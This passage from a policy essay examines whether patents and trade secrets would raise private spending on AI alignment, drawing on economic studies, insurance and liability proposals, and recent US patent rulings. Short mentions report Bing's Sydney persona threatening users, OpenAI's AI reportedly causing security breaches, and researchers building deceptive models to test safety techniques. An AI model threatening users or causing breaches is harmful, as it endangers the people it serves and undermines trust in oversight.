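Ganglmair and Reimers (2024) found in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* that this drop in patenting was largest for processes, meaning ways of making or doing something. Many alignment techniques are processes, and a customer who talks to a finished model cannot see how the developer trained it. If alignment followed the same pattern, stronger protection for secrets might increase research by a few per cent and reduce what developers publish by much more.

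Employees can also take secrets with them when they change jobs, and some American courts have tried to prevent this. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court can temporarily bar someone from taking a job that she could not do without using her old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, a PepsiCo manager named William Redmond accepted a job in 1994 at Quaker, which owned Gatorade. A court kept him out of the job until May 1995, even though he had no agreement with PepsiCo not to work for a competitor.

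*Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) found signs that stronger trade secret protection reduces innovation, although employers might be expected to invest more in research when inventors can't leave with the results. The study followed 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003. It compared inventors in states that adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets courts stop people from taking jobs where they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets, with inventors elsewhere. It counted each inventor's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. This measure fell by 4 to 6% in the few years after a state adopted the doctrine.

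The study's main weakness is that employers may have switched from patents to secrecy, as Png's results suggest, while inventors remained as productive as before. Contigiani and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at simpler products, such as chemicals and food, which contain few patentable parts. A company with only one invention to patent loses a lot by keeping it secret, so it is unlikely to switch. In these industries, patents still drew about 5% fewer citations after the doctrine took effect.

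Contigiani and colleagues suspect that inventors had less reason to excel. An excellent patent can attract other employers, but that helps an inventor little if a court will not let her change jobs. Consistent with this, inventors of simpler products shifted towards inventions with uses in many fields, which might impress employers that did not compete with their own.

For complex products, which include computers and electronics, the citations per patent hardly changed. A switch to secrecy is also more plausible for these products. The study therefore gives less reason for concern about AI than its headline figure alone would, and like Bertolotti's, it does not measure what companies spent. Many developers could not use the doctrine anyway, because California and many other states have rejected it and federal law leaves the choice to them, according to the legal blog Written Description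 (2018). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California.

### How much of this applies to alignment?

Williams concluded in 2017 that there was "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on whether stronger patents encourage research into new technologies. Bertolotti's study is the most serious attempt since then to provide such evidence, but its main estimate is too fragile to change her conclusion. Even if every positive result were accurate, we could learn little about alignment from most of them.

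Drugs are unusual. Mansfield's survey and the cancer study both concern products that cost a great deal to develop, that a patent can define precisely, and that may sell for decades. An alignment technique may also cost a great deal to develop, but a patent can't define it precisely, and it probably won't sell for decades.

A more basic problem is that the studies measure the effect of years at the end of a patent. The 1995 reform changed the end date of patents that lasted about 17 years. The cancer study also covers products that still sell when their patents run out, so a year lost to trials is a year of lost income. An eighteenth year is worth nothing to a developer whose technique is already obsolete, so a 20.9% response to such a year in other industries is no evidence of how AI developers would react.

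Bertolotti's own data offer some support for this. Owners must pay fees to keep an American patent in force, and in the average field they kept only about 29% of patents alive for the full term. In fields where owners were less likely than usual to keep patents that long, the effect of an extra month was 1.1% rather than 1.7%. Some effect remained, perhaps because a few valuable patents in those fields still run the full term. For techniques that are all obsolete within a few years, the effect should be close to zero.

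Supporters of exclusive rights could use the same reasoning to argue the opposite. If firms respond at all to protection that begins 17 years from now, they should respond far more to protection next year. An extra year makes a 17-year patent about 6% longer, but it would triple a six-month head start. The studies may therefore greatly understate how much exclusivity could raise research spending on a short-lived technique, if the developer gets that exclusivity early.

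That is a fair point in theory, and none of the studies refutes it. But a patent that takes years to grant does not provide early exclusivity, whereas secrecy does, so the closest evidence is Png's result for computers, an increase of about 3%. If the same held for alignment, a developer that spends $100 million a year on it would spend $103 million. Even this comparison is loose, because Png measured the effect of better legal remedies for firms that could already keep secrets. AI developers can already keep their techniques secret without any new law. The more important question for them is how much less they would spend if they had to publish, and none of these studies answers it.

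The extra money might also not go to alignment. Png measured companies' research as a whole, and stronger trade secret protection would cover a developer's methods for making models more capable as well as its methods for aligning them. If customers pay more for capability, a developer with better-protected secrets might put most of its new spending there, and alignment could end up with a smaller share of a larger budget. A right that applied only to alignment techniques would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which techniques qualify, and RLHF would be hard to classify because it makes models both more useful and better behaved.

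## Who would pay for an exclusive alignment technique?

An exclusive right lets a developer keep what customers will pay for an alignment technique, so the right is worth little if customers will pay little. Developers may spend too little on alignment because rivals copy their techniques and because many of the people a technique protects pay nothing for it. Patents and secrecy can reduce the copying, but they don't get those people to pay.

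Suppose a technique stops an AI model from helping criminals break into hospital computers. Hospitals and their patients benefit, but most of them are not the developer's customers. The developer's honest customers hardly notice the technique, and its criminal customers would prefer a model without it. A patent would let the developer charge other developers for using the technique, but their customers would not pay extra for it either, so the patent could be almost worthless even if it were perfectly enforceable.

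A break-in of this kind is a third-party harm, meaning damage from an AI system to people who are neither its developer nor its customers. Preventing such harm may be very valuable to society yet add almost nothing to π, the yearly profit from an exclusive technique.

Economists who study pollution have long dealt with the same two problems, which Adam Jaffe, Richard Newell and Robert Stavins described in *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (2005). A company that invents a cleaner furnace loses part of the return to imitators, as any inventor does. It also struggles to find buyers, because a factory that installs the furnace bears the whole cost while its neighbours breathe the cleaner air. Markets therefore undersupply clean technology, and the three economists argued for policies that address both problems. A patent would stop the imitators, but factories would still have little reason to buy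 the furnace until the law limited their smoke or made them pay for it.

The comparison is too pessimistic for some alignment techniques, because a better-aligned model is often a better product, while a cleaner furnace may make exactly the same steel as a dirty one. The value of an exclusive right therefore depends on what the technique does and who notices its effects.

### Techniques that make models more useful

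*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 paper by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, gives some idea of which work developers had commercial reasons to fund. It covers 80 papers on making AI systems safe from large-scale accidents and misuse, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It also considers whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. The table gives the number of papers and summarises the assessment of usefulness.

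| Kind of work | Papers | Effect on the usefulness of products |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Large, because models respond more helpfully |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up uses where failures are costly |
| Safety tests | 9 | Some insight into how to make models more capable |
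| Honesty | 3 | Large, because models give fewer false answers |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Possibly negative, because agents may become less capable |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Little at present, and possibly negative |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |
| Building misaligned models to study | 1 | Little |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Growing, as agents work together more |
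| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, beyond allowing riskier models to be used |

Companies usually published most on the kinds of research that improved products, but not always. Honest models would sell well, yet only three papers were about honesty. Some work on honesty was very theoretical, and Delaney and colleagues thought companies might keep useful results to themselves. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its values more than the incentives of AI companies in general.

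The count is weak evidence about spending, because a short paper counts as much as a huge project. It also misses the research that matters most for exclusive rights, since a developer that relies on secrecy doesn't publish. The field has also changed since July 2024, when the sample included no company papers on controlling models that may be misaligned. By November 2026, OpenAI was bringing in outside groups to examine its monitoring systems, among other things, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

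Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of an alignment technique that pays for itself. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also makes chatbots easier to sell. A model that has only learned to predict text may continue a user's question instead of answering it, while a model trained with RLHF tries to answer. That is a large improvement for a company selling a chatbot, and the company sees the benefit within months.

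The basic RLHF method appeared in a 2017 paper that any company could read. Developers kept refining it anyway, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes RLHF and its descendants as still central to the most advanced systems. Developers did not need a monopoly on the method to keep investing in it, though we can't tell how much more they would have spent if nobody could copy their refinements.

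Other alignment techniques can be much harder to sell. In debate, for example, two copies of an AI argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge soundly decide something she could not work out alone. The method may eventually help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but it did little for the products on sale in 2024. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour refinements to RLHF, which brought benefits sooner and more reliably.

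Guest and colleagues warn that governments and charities may only replace money developers would have spent anyway if they fund alignment work that mainly makes products more useful. An exclusive right carries a similar risk with RLHF, and would do little to encourage work on debate.

### Accidents that customers notice

Customers will also pay to avoid accidents that happen often and affect them directly. AI models sometimes present made-up information as fact, and chatbots have told people about company policies that do not exist. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the developer that solved this problem would gain a large advantage, because unreliable models are hard to use in finance and other fields where mistakes are expensive. Competition should therefore lead developers to spend a good deal on solving it without help from the law.

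Bad publicity can have the same effect. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in 2023, a persona called Sydney threatened users and damaged the company's reputation. A technique that prevents such an episode is valuable to the developer even if no customer pays extra for it. The developer keeps this benefit even if rivals copy the technique, so it has some reason to pay for the technique without an exclusive right.

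Developers may still put their money elsewhere. Training models with more data and computing power has improved them fairly predictably, while a new method for reducing false answers may fail. The insurance paper suggests that when progress on reliability stalls, research money flows back into making models bigger. A safety technique has to compete on profit with these other uses of the money.

Customers also need to be able to tell which model is safer. Ordinary users can try several chatbots and read published comparisons of how often each one makes things up. A bank that plans to use a model throughout its business has a harder job, because problems may appear only months later and in ways nobody thought to test. If the bank cannot tell a safe model from one whose developer merely says it is safe, it will not pay much extra for either. An exclusive right would not solve this problem, and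 a secret technique might make it worse, since outsiders would find it harder to check the developer's claims.

Insurers might help, because they would lose money by charging too little to insure an unsafe model. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now sell insurance for AI products, as do the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. If safer models were cheaper to insure, customers would have a reason to prefer them and developers a reason to make their models safer. According to the insurance paper, these policies so far cover only small and medium-sized accidents.

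### Start-ups and their investors

The optimists' best evidence is that investors have put large sums into companies whose main product is alignment. *AI Safety Needs Startups*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a start-up can build safety into products other companies already use, and can raise more money than a charity. It also argues that a start-up can learn from its customers what works, whereas a grant-funded research group may spend years on something nobody needs. The essay concedes that some critical work is hard to support commercially.

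Goodfire, a company in San Francisco, works on interpretability. Less than a year after its founding, it raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its product is a platform that customers use to examine what a model has learned, change its behaviour and monitor it in use, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire says it used interpretability to guide one language model's training, which halved the rate at which the model made things up.

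Some of Goodfire's customers want to find out what scientific models have learned about the world, which is a different goal from alignment. Goodfire studied Prima Mente's model of gene regulation and found a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute on similar projects. This income makes interpretability easier to fund, but it also means Goodfire's valuation overstates what people will pay for alignment alone.

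The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to find out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. A developer in that position has its own reason to pay for a better understanding of its models, even without demand from customers.

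It is less clear that exclusive rights had much to do with the price. The announcement of Goodfire's $150 million round mentions its researchers, techniques and partners, but no patents. The company regularly publishes research while selling its platform, though it may still hold patents or keep its best methods secret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. A buyer may want the people who can continue the research as much as the techniques they have found.

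Two funding rounds and a possible sale are also better evidence of investors' hopes than of customers' spending. An investor might pay $1.25 billion for a company with little revenue if it expects a large developer to buy the company. Goodfire shows that alignment research can attract private money without an obvious patent. But we don't know whether stronger exclusive rights would attract more, and Goodfire halves false answers, which is an improvement that customers notice.

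### When a provider has no rivals

Even when customers pay for safety, a developer may collect too little of the gain to do as much research as those customers want. Tsoy's model shows how this can happen even to a company that nobody can copy. In the model, one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the loss, not the provider. The model has four steps.

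1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training that benefits every client.
2. The provider bargains with each client separately over the fee for using its AI.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and competition between them determines prices.

The provider makes its decision by working backwards from step 3, when each client adds training until another dollar spent on it would save less than a dollar in accidents. If the provider has already done some of the work, the client does less. Up to a point, then, the provider's research saves clients money on training but doesn't make the final product safer. Clients will pay a higher fee for those savings.

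However, each client keeps part of what it saves, because the provider has already paid for the research by the time they bargain and cannot threaten not to do it if the fee is too low. The provider therefore stops investing too soon.

As an invented example, suppose a provider has ten clients. Savings rise with the square root of research spending, so each client saves $10 million if the provider spends $25 million and $20 million if it spends $100 million. The provider and each client bargain and split that client's saving equally. If the provider spends $25 million, it collects $50 million in extra fees and makes a profit of $25 million. If it spends $100 million, it collects $100 million and only breaks even. The provider therefore spends $25 million, its most profitable option, although after research costs it and its clients would together gain $100 million from the larger programme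 and only $75 million from the smaller one.

More generally, when clients pay a flat subscription and still do some training of their own, the provider does roughly a fraction

φ<sup>1/(1 − ρ)</sup>

of the safety training that would maximise the industry's total profit. Here φ is the provider's share of the gain from each deal, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's training carries over to the clients' own tasks. In the example both are one half, so the fraction is a quarter. If the provider collected 80% of the gain instead, the fraction would rise to 64%.

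The provider invests even less if it charges by the amount of text its AI processes instead of charging a flat subscription, because clients then use the AI less. The clients would all be better off if they agreed to pay for more research together, but they do not reach such an agreement when each bargains over its fees separately.

Underinvestment is not certain, though. When clients compete fiercely, each wants a safer product partly to take business from the others. That can lead clients to spend more on safety than is best for the industry's profits, and the provider can earn some of this money by doing the work for them. Tsoy also assumes that the clients are all alike and that none of them can use access to the AI to drive the others out of business. The model supports the claim that a provider *may* underinvest, but it does not establish whether real providers do.

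The provider in Tsoy's model has no rivals that could copy its work, so it already has the protection that exclusive rights would give. A patent might help a real developer bargain for higher fees, since its clients could not get the same technique elsewhere, but it would not usually let the developer collect the whole gain. The model excludes catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Third-party harm is therefore a reason for underinvestment beyond the one Tsoy found.

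### Rare disasters

Customers have the least reason to pay for work on rare disasters. If a technique lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, no customer will notice a difference in the product, and most of the people the technique protects will never have been customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that developers neglect such work for this reason and because they are racing to win customers. A start-up that loses money every year may worry more about falling behind its competitors than about an unlikely accident.

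The insurance paper offers some evidence of neglect. It cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing a model, and it notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said that the field should prioritize safety research "more" or "much more". When the survey's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, the total stayed about the same but fewer people chose "much more". The paper takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That is a lot to infer from a small change in wording, and the survey measured researchers' opinions, not companies' spending.

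Much of the benefit of exploratory research also goes to other companies, and an exclusive right would in principle let the developer keep more of it. But the developer would first need a technique that someone wants to buy, and a better understanding of how a future AI might deceive people may not lead to one for years, if ever.

A right that did raise spending could increase harm to outsiders in some cases. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which an AI system becomes safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for society to want it released. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer can earn $500 million from a new system, and that a serious accident would cost the developer $2 billion and outsiders $50 billion. If the chance of an accident is 30%, the developer expects to lose $600 million and holds the system back. If a new technique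 cuts the chance to 10%, the developer expects to lose only $200 million and releases the system, which exposes outsiders to an expected loss of $5 billion.

A technique that cut the chance of an accident to nearly zero would make everyone better off. The problem is that the developer decides when the system is safe enough to release, and it ignores most of the harm an accident would cause. Funding more research through exclusive rights would not change how the developer decides. Guest and colleagues suggest that regulators should be able to block releases that pose more risk than society will accept.

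### Liability and regulation

If a court makes a developer pay for harm its AI does to a third party, such as a hospital, a technique that prevents the harm saves the developer money. The $40 million project has a one in four chance of producing a technique that stays useful for three years, and customers would pay only an extra $5 million a year for it. If the technique also saved its developer $100 million a year in compensation, the expected savings alone would be $75 million over the three years, and the developer would go ahead.

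Unlike extra sales, this saving does not depend on keeping rivals out. If another developer copies the technique, the first still avoids the accidents and the compensation. Competition may eventually force both to pass some of the saving on to customers through lower prices, so protection from copying could still matter. But liability can make a project worth funding even without an exclusive right. If a technique protects only strangers, an exclusive right to it has no value until someone has to pay for the harm.

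Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. In the 2025 insurance paper, Cristian Trout considered a sudden liability of $20 billion. He judged that companies such as Google and Microsoft could pay it, but that it might bankrupt several smaller developers. Yet he concluded that other distortions in the industry might matter at least as much as limited assets, and doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. The threat of a lawsuit also wouldn't deter a developer from risking a disaster that destroyed it along with everyone else, because no court case would follow.

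Liability can also discourage research. Scientists sometimes deliberately build a deceptive model to test whether a safety technique would correct it. Delaney and colleagues point out that such a study could later help prove that the company that ran it knew about a danger and did too little. A company might therefore decide that it is safer not to investigate.

Regulation can create demand more directly, by requiring companies to meet a standard. Evidence from pollution control suggests that this leads to more private research. Jaffe and Karen Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), compared American manufacturing industries over the 1970s and 1980s. When an industry's spending to comply with environmental rules rose by 1%, its research spending later rose by about 0.15%. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling the cost of compliance would be associated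 with about 11% more research spending.

The result has two weaknesses. Jaffe and Palmer measured all of an industry's research, so some of the increase may have been unrelated to pollution. They also found little evidence that the industries took out more patents, so companies may have spent more to meet the rules without inventing much. Still, carmakers and other polluters had to find ways to meet standards that their customers had not asked for, and an AI developer would be in a similar position.

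In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard either raises total spending on safety or leaves it unchanged, whether it applies to the provider or to its clients. If the standard is too strict, clients may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents have a similar effect. Subsidies raise spending without cutting profits, but they cost public money. These results assume perfect enforcement. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety rule could backfire. Tsoy attributes this to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining. It is therefore hard to predict from theory how a weak rule would affect real companies.

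A rule also creates demand only for what it measures. The European Union's AI Act requires tests of general-purpose AI systems, which gives companies a reason to develop them. But companies benefit from tests that their own models can pass, so Delaney and colleagues think governments and charities should also fund rigorous ones. An exclusive right might worsen this conflict of interest if it let a developer control the test that regulators rely on.

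Even a voluntary promise to a government can bring a safety company work, though that demand can shrink if the company that made the promise reconsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other groups to assess its AI from inside the company. It presented this as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but notes that the assessors have less access than Altman promised in September, when he said they would be treated like employees.

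### A joint venture through insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a way to deal with both copying and third-party harm. Governments would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer. This could be a mutual, owned by the companies it covers, or a pool run by several insurance companies. The insurer would have to pay for a disaster at any of the developers, so it would have a reason to do safety research and share the results with all of them. Requiring developers to join would in effect make them pay for a joint research venture.

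Copying would then no longer be a problem, because every company that used the results would have helped pay for them. Developers would not need exclusive rights against one another, and nobody would have to go without a technique that could prevent an accident. Harm to third parties would also count, up to the insurance limit. Outsiders would still bear any harm beyond that limit, and any harm for which courts did not hold a developer responsible.

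The American nuclear industry is the closest precedent. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, plant owners realised that a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They founded an institute that inspects plants, does research and collects good practice. The industry's mutual insurer covers only members of the institute and uses its inspections when setting premiums. The insurance paper describes the result as unusually successful self-regulation, but adds that the government's power to close plants helped make it work.

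Insurance alone did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island. The plant's owners were already insured against claims from outsiders, through an ordinary insurer rather than a mutual. The paper cites this as a sign that mutuals work better, but one case cannot establish that, and the industry changed in many other ways after the accident. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

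An insurer would probably pay for better ways to test the models its members already sell, and to control those that may be misaligned. It would have little reason to fund an entirely new way of building AI that none of its members uses, because the research could take many years and its benefits might go to companies that do not exist yet. Trout still regards public grants as essential for this kind of research, and a government could also offer a prize for it.

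## Can developers obtain and enforce exclusive rights over alignment techniques?

Even if customers would pay for an alignment technique, the developer has to stop rivals from using it. In the United States, a developer can probably patent some new training methods, but it may wait years for the patent and then be unable to prove that a rival uses the method. Secrecy takes effect at once and suits methods that customers never see, although AI secrets get out in several ways. The argument's third premise, that patents or secrecy would stop rivals from using the technique, is therefore weaker for patents than for secrecy.

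### The American bar on abstract ideas

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. This is a problem for AI developers because training a model consists of calculations that adjust its weights. Since the Supreme Court decided *Alice v. CLS Bank* in 2014, courts have used a two-step test, asking whether a patent claim amounts to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds an inventive concept. Carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer does not count as an inventive concept.

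In April 2025, the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, considered for the first time whether a company can patent the use of established machine learning methods on a new kind of data. Recentive Analytics had sued the broadcaster Fox for infringing its patents on using machine learning to schedule events. Recentive argued that its software trained a model and used it to update schedules in real time. The court answered that repeated training is part of the nature of machine learning, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's summary, *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp*. Recentive lost because it had used machine learning without improving it. But the court did not rule out every patent on machine learning, and Crowell & Moring's *First Impressions Matter* (2025) notes that the court suggested improvements to machine learning itself might qualify.

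Five months later, the US patent office ruled more favorably on a training method from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The method addresses catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task can lose its ability to do an earlier one. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old task, then limits changes to the important weights while the network learns the new one. The office's appeal board had earlier dismissed the method as a mathematical algorithm, and had cited the Recentive decision when it refused to reconsider.

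In *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel led by the office's new director, John Squires, overturned that finding. The panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics, but held that they also improved how the model works by letting it keep its old knowledge and use less storage. The office made the decision binding on its own staff in November 2025. A month later, Kim (2025) told examiners in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* not to dismiss the technical details of a claim without explaining why.

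The decision did not give Google a patent. An examiner had also rejected the method as obvious, and Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* notes that the panel left that rejection in place.

In principle, the two decisions are consistent, because Recentive applied known methods to a new use, while DeepMind changed the method. But even after the patent office grants a patent, a court can still invalidate it when its owner sues someone. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. A month later, Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026) still described how the courts would reconcile Desjardins with Recentive as an open question.

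Courts have continued to rule against patent owners in 2026. In February, the Federal Circuit upheld Amazon's victory over a company with a patent on a type of machine learning, as Mealey's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026) reported. In July, it ruled against Dental Monitoring, which had patented the use of a "deep learning device" to analyse photographs of teeth. The claims required training on more than 1,000 labelled images, but the court considered that an ordinary part of machine learning. The patents also listed well-known networks that would do the job, which counted against the company. According to Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*, the ruling does not bind later panels, but it shows judges applying Recentive to a very different use of AI.

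The Supreme Court does not seem eager to intervene. On 16 November, it declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). Congress could change the rules instead. *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* (Osenga, 2026) urged it to do so in July, when a Senate committee was due to examine the proposed Patent Eligibility Restoration Act.

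### Which alignment techniques could qualify?

Suppose a developer finds that RLHF, the established method of training on human feedback, stops a legal chatbot from inventing court cases. Under Recentive, the developer probably couldn't patent this use of RLHF, because it only applies a known method to a new subject. Adding 5,000 labelled examples of invented cases to the claim would probably not help either, given what happened to Dental Monitoring.

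The developer would have a better chance with a new way of adjusting the weights. Companies often train a finished model further for their own purposes, which can weaken its safety training. A method that protects the safety training would closely resemble DeepMind's, and the patent office would probably find it eligible. A court might agree, since the method improves the model itself, but the Desjardins panel could also point to savings in storage and a simpler system. A developer whose technique only makes answers more honest would have to persuade a judge that honesty is a technical improvement, and the outcome is hard to predict.

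Methods for checking a model could be judged too abstract to patent. The Federal Circuit usually treats collecting, analysing and displaying information as abstract, and a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and warns of possible deception could fit that description. But the same court has upheld patents on scanning for viruses and on watching network traffic for suspicious activity, and Kim lists both as good examples for examiners. A claim to a particular way of detecting deception therefore has a much better chance than a claim to the general idea.

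A more specific claim is also easier to avoid. A rival infringes a claim only if it uses every feature in it, so changing one step of a training method may be enough to avoid infringement. The share of applications that succeed is therefore a poor guide to how useful patents are. Among new American applications filed between 1996 and 2005, about 56% led directly to a patent, and 71% did when related follow-up applications are included. But Williams explains that examiners often reject the first version and applicants then narrow their claims, sometimes until the patent has little economic value.

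European law bars patents on mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", but the European Patent Office grants patents on AI methods that serve a technical purpose or are adapted to how a particular kind of computer works. Under its guidelines, using a neural network to detect irregular heartbeats counts as technical, but sorting documents by their content does not. A technique that keeps an AI system from damaging factory equipment would probably qualify, but one that makes a chatbot more truthful might not, because examiners could see truthfulness as a quality of the text rather than the machine.

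### Waiting for the patent

A developer can't enforce a patent until the patent office grants it. That can take three to five years, according to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, an August 2024 post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat. But OpenAI received some of its US patents within nine or ten months of applying. It applied directly in the United States, and in some cases skipped the earlier preliminary application, which would have extended the protection by up to a year but delayed the grant by as long.

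That is a sensible trade for a technique that may soon be obsolete. In the $40 million example, the developer needed a patent within ten months to make the research worth funding. A patent granted as quickly as OpenAI's would just meet that deadline, but one granted after the usual wait would miss it.

A dispute over eligibility can take far longer. Google filed the Desjardins application in January 2019 and still had no patent on it in September 2025. During that time, the field went from early language models to agents that could write software. Few alignment techniques will matter as much six and a half years after their discovery as they did at first.

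To compensate for the delay, American law sometimes lets an owner, once the patent is granted, claim a reasonable royalty for a rival's use of the technique between the application's publication and the grant. But the rival must have known about the application, and the claims must have stayed substantially the same. Applicants usually narrow their claims before the grant, so developers can't count on this money.

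### Papers that come before the application

An invention must be new when the developer applies to patent it. In the United States, inventors have a year to apply after publishing their own work. The European Patent Office allows almost no such delay, so a developer that wants protection in both places has to apply before posting a paper. The 2017 paper on RLHF made the basic method unpatentable for everyone, including the researchers who developed it, once their time to apply had run out.

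This is mostly a matter of planning. Other people's papers are a bigger obstacle, because an examiner can combine earlier methods and conclude that a new one was obvious. Alignment researchers have published many variations on training with human feedback, so a developer that finds another useful one may have trouble showing that it wasn't obvious. Squires wants examiners to rely more on tests such as novelty and obviousness and less on the bar on abstract ideas. Quinn Emanuel quotes him calling those tests the "traditional and appropriate tools" for limiting patents. A more lenient policy on eligibility may therefore just move the dispute to obviousness, where Google's application had already run into trouble.

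### Proving that a rival uses the method

Developers train their models in private, so customers and competitors see a model's answers but usually cannot tell which training method produced them. If a rival's model becomes more honest, the rival may have copied a patented technique, found a different one or collected better data. A court can make the rival hand over records once a lawsuit is under way, but the patent owner needs reasonable grounds to start one.

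The best evidence that a rival has infringed a patent on a training method may come from the rival's own papers. This makes the patent easiest to enforce against companies that publish their methods, and gives those companies a reason to publish less. Alignment research could then become more secretive even though the patent is public.

The owner would also need patents where rivals train their models, because a patent has force only in the country or region that granted it. A large developer can train models in data centres around the world. *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, reports that only about 9% of generative AI inventions newly published in 2025 appeared in the patent records of two or more jurisdictions. That share is low partly because Chinese applicants mostly file at home, and it may rise as applicants extend recent filings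 abroad. Still, a rival could avoid many of these patents by training a model elsewhere.

Even with good evidence, a large developer may prefer not to sue another, because the other company probably holds patents too and can countersue. Calvin and Leung (2020) recount in *Who owns artificial intelligence?* that Google's senior patent counsel once compared this to "mutually assured destruction". They add that in 2011, when Apple and Google were fighting over smartphones, each spent more on the patent battle than on research and development.

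Google and DeepMind have said that they hold AI patents for defence, not to start lawsuits. If other developers do the same, patents would do little to stop the largest companies from copying each other's alignment techniques. The patents would be a greater threat to a start-up that has none of its own to retaliate with.

### Why manufacturers prefer secrecy

Manufacturers faced some of the same difficulties long before AI, and two large surveys covered how they protected their inventions. In the Yale survey, published in 1987, managers rated six methods, including patents, secrecy and lead time (the advantage of being first), on a seven-point scale. The survey received 650 responses from 130 lines of business. For new processes, managers rated patents lowest, below secrecy and lead time. They rated patents higher for new products, but still below lead time and sales or service efforts.

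The Carnegie Mellon survey, published in 2000, tested whether reforms in the 1980s had made patents more useful. In it, 1,478 research units of American manufacturers reported what share of their innovations each method had protected effectively. Patents still did not rank first in any industry, although makers of drugs and medical equipment considered them important for their products.

Training methods are processes too, so the surveys give developers good reason to expect secrecy to protect them better than patents. But the surveys are old, and a factory's process may depend on machinery and experience that a competitor cannot quickly reproduce. A new alignment technique might consist of one good idea and a few lines of code, which would make it harder to protect through secrecy.

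Secrecy suits some start-ups less well. For example, a start-up that sells a test for deceptive models may have to explain the test before a developer will trust the results.

A developer can sometimes apply for a patent and still keep the invention secret if the application fails. An American applicant who does not want foreign protection can ask the patent office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent. Williams cites a study in which 85% of the applicants who had this option let the office publish earlier. They may have wanted investors or potential partners to know what they had invented.

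### How AI secrets get out

The most obvious way for a secret technique to reach a competitor is through employees who change jobs. A company can sue someone who takes confidential files to a competitor, but it cannot stop her from using her general skill and experience. California also refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who knows that one way of rewarding honest answers works and five others don't can save her new employer months of experiments without taking any files. If she does break the law, her old employer has the same difficulty as a patent owner in finding out what happens in the rival's training runs.

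A developer could respond by telling fewer employees about each technique, but alignment techniques are most useful when many teams apply them. It could also forbid its researchers to publish, though that would make recruiting somewhat harder. Apple was known for its secrecy, which made it harder to hire machine learning researchers while competitors let theirs publish. In 2017, Apple started a machine learning journal and allowed its researchers to present at the main conferences, as Calvin and Leung describe.

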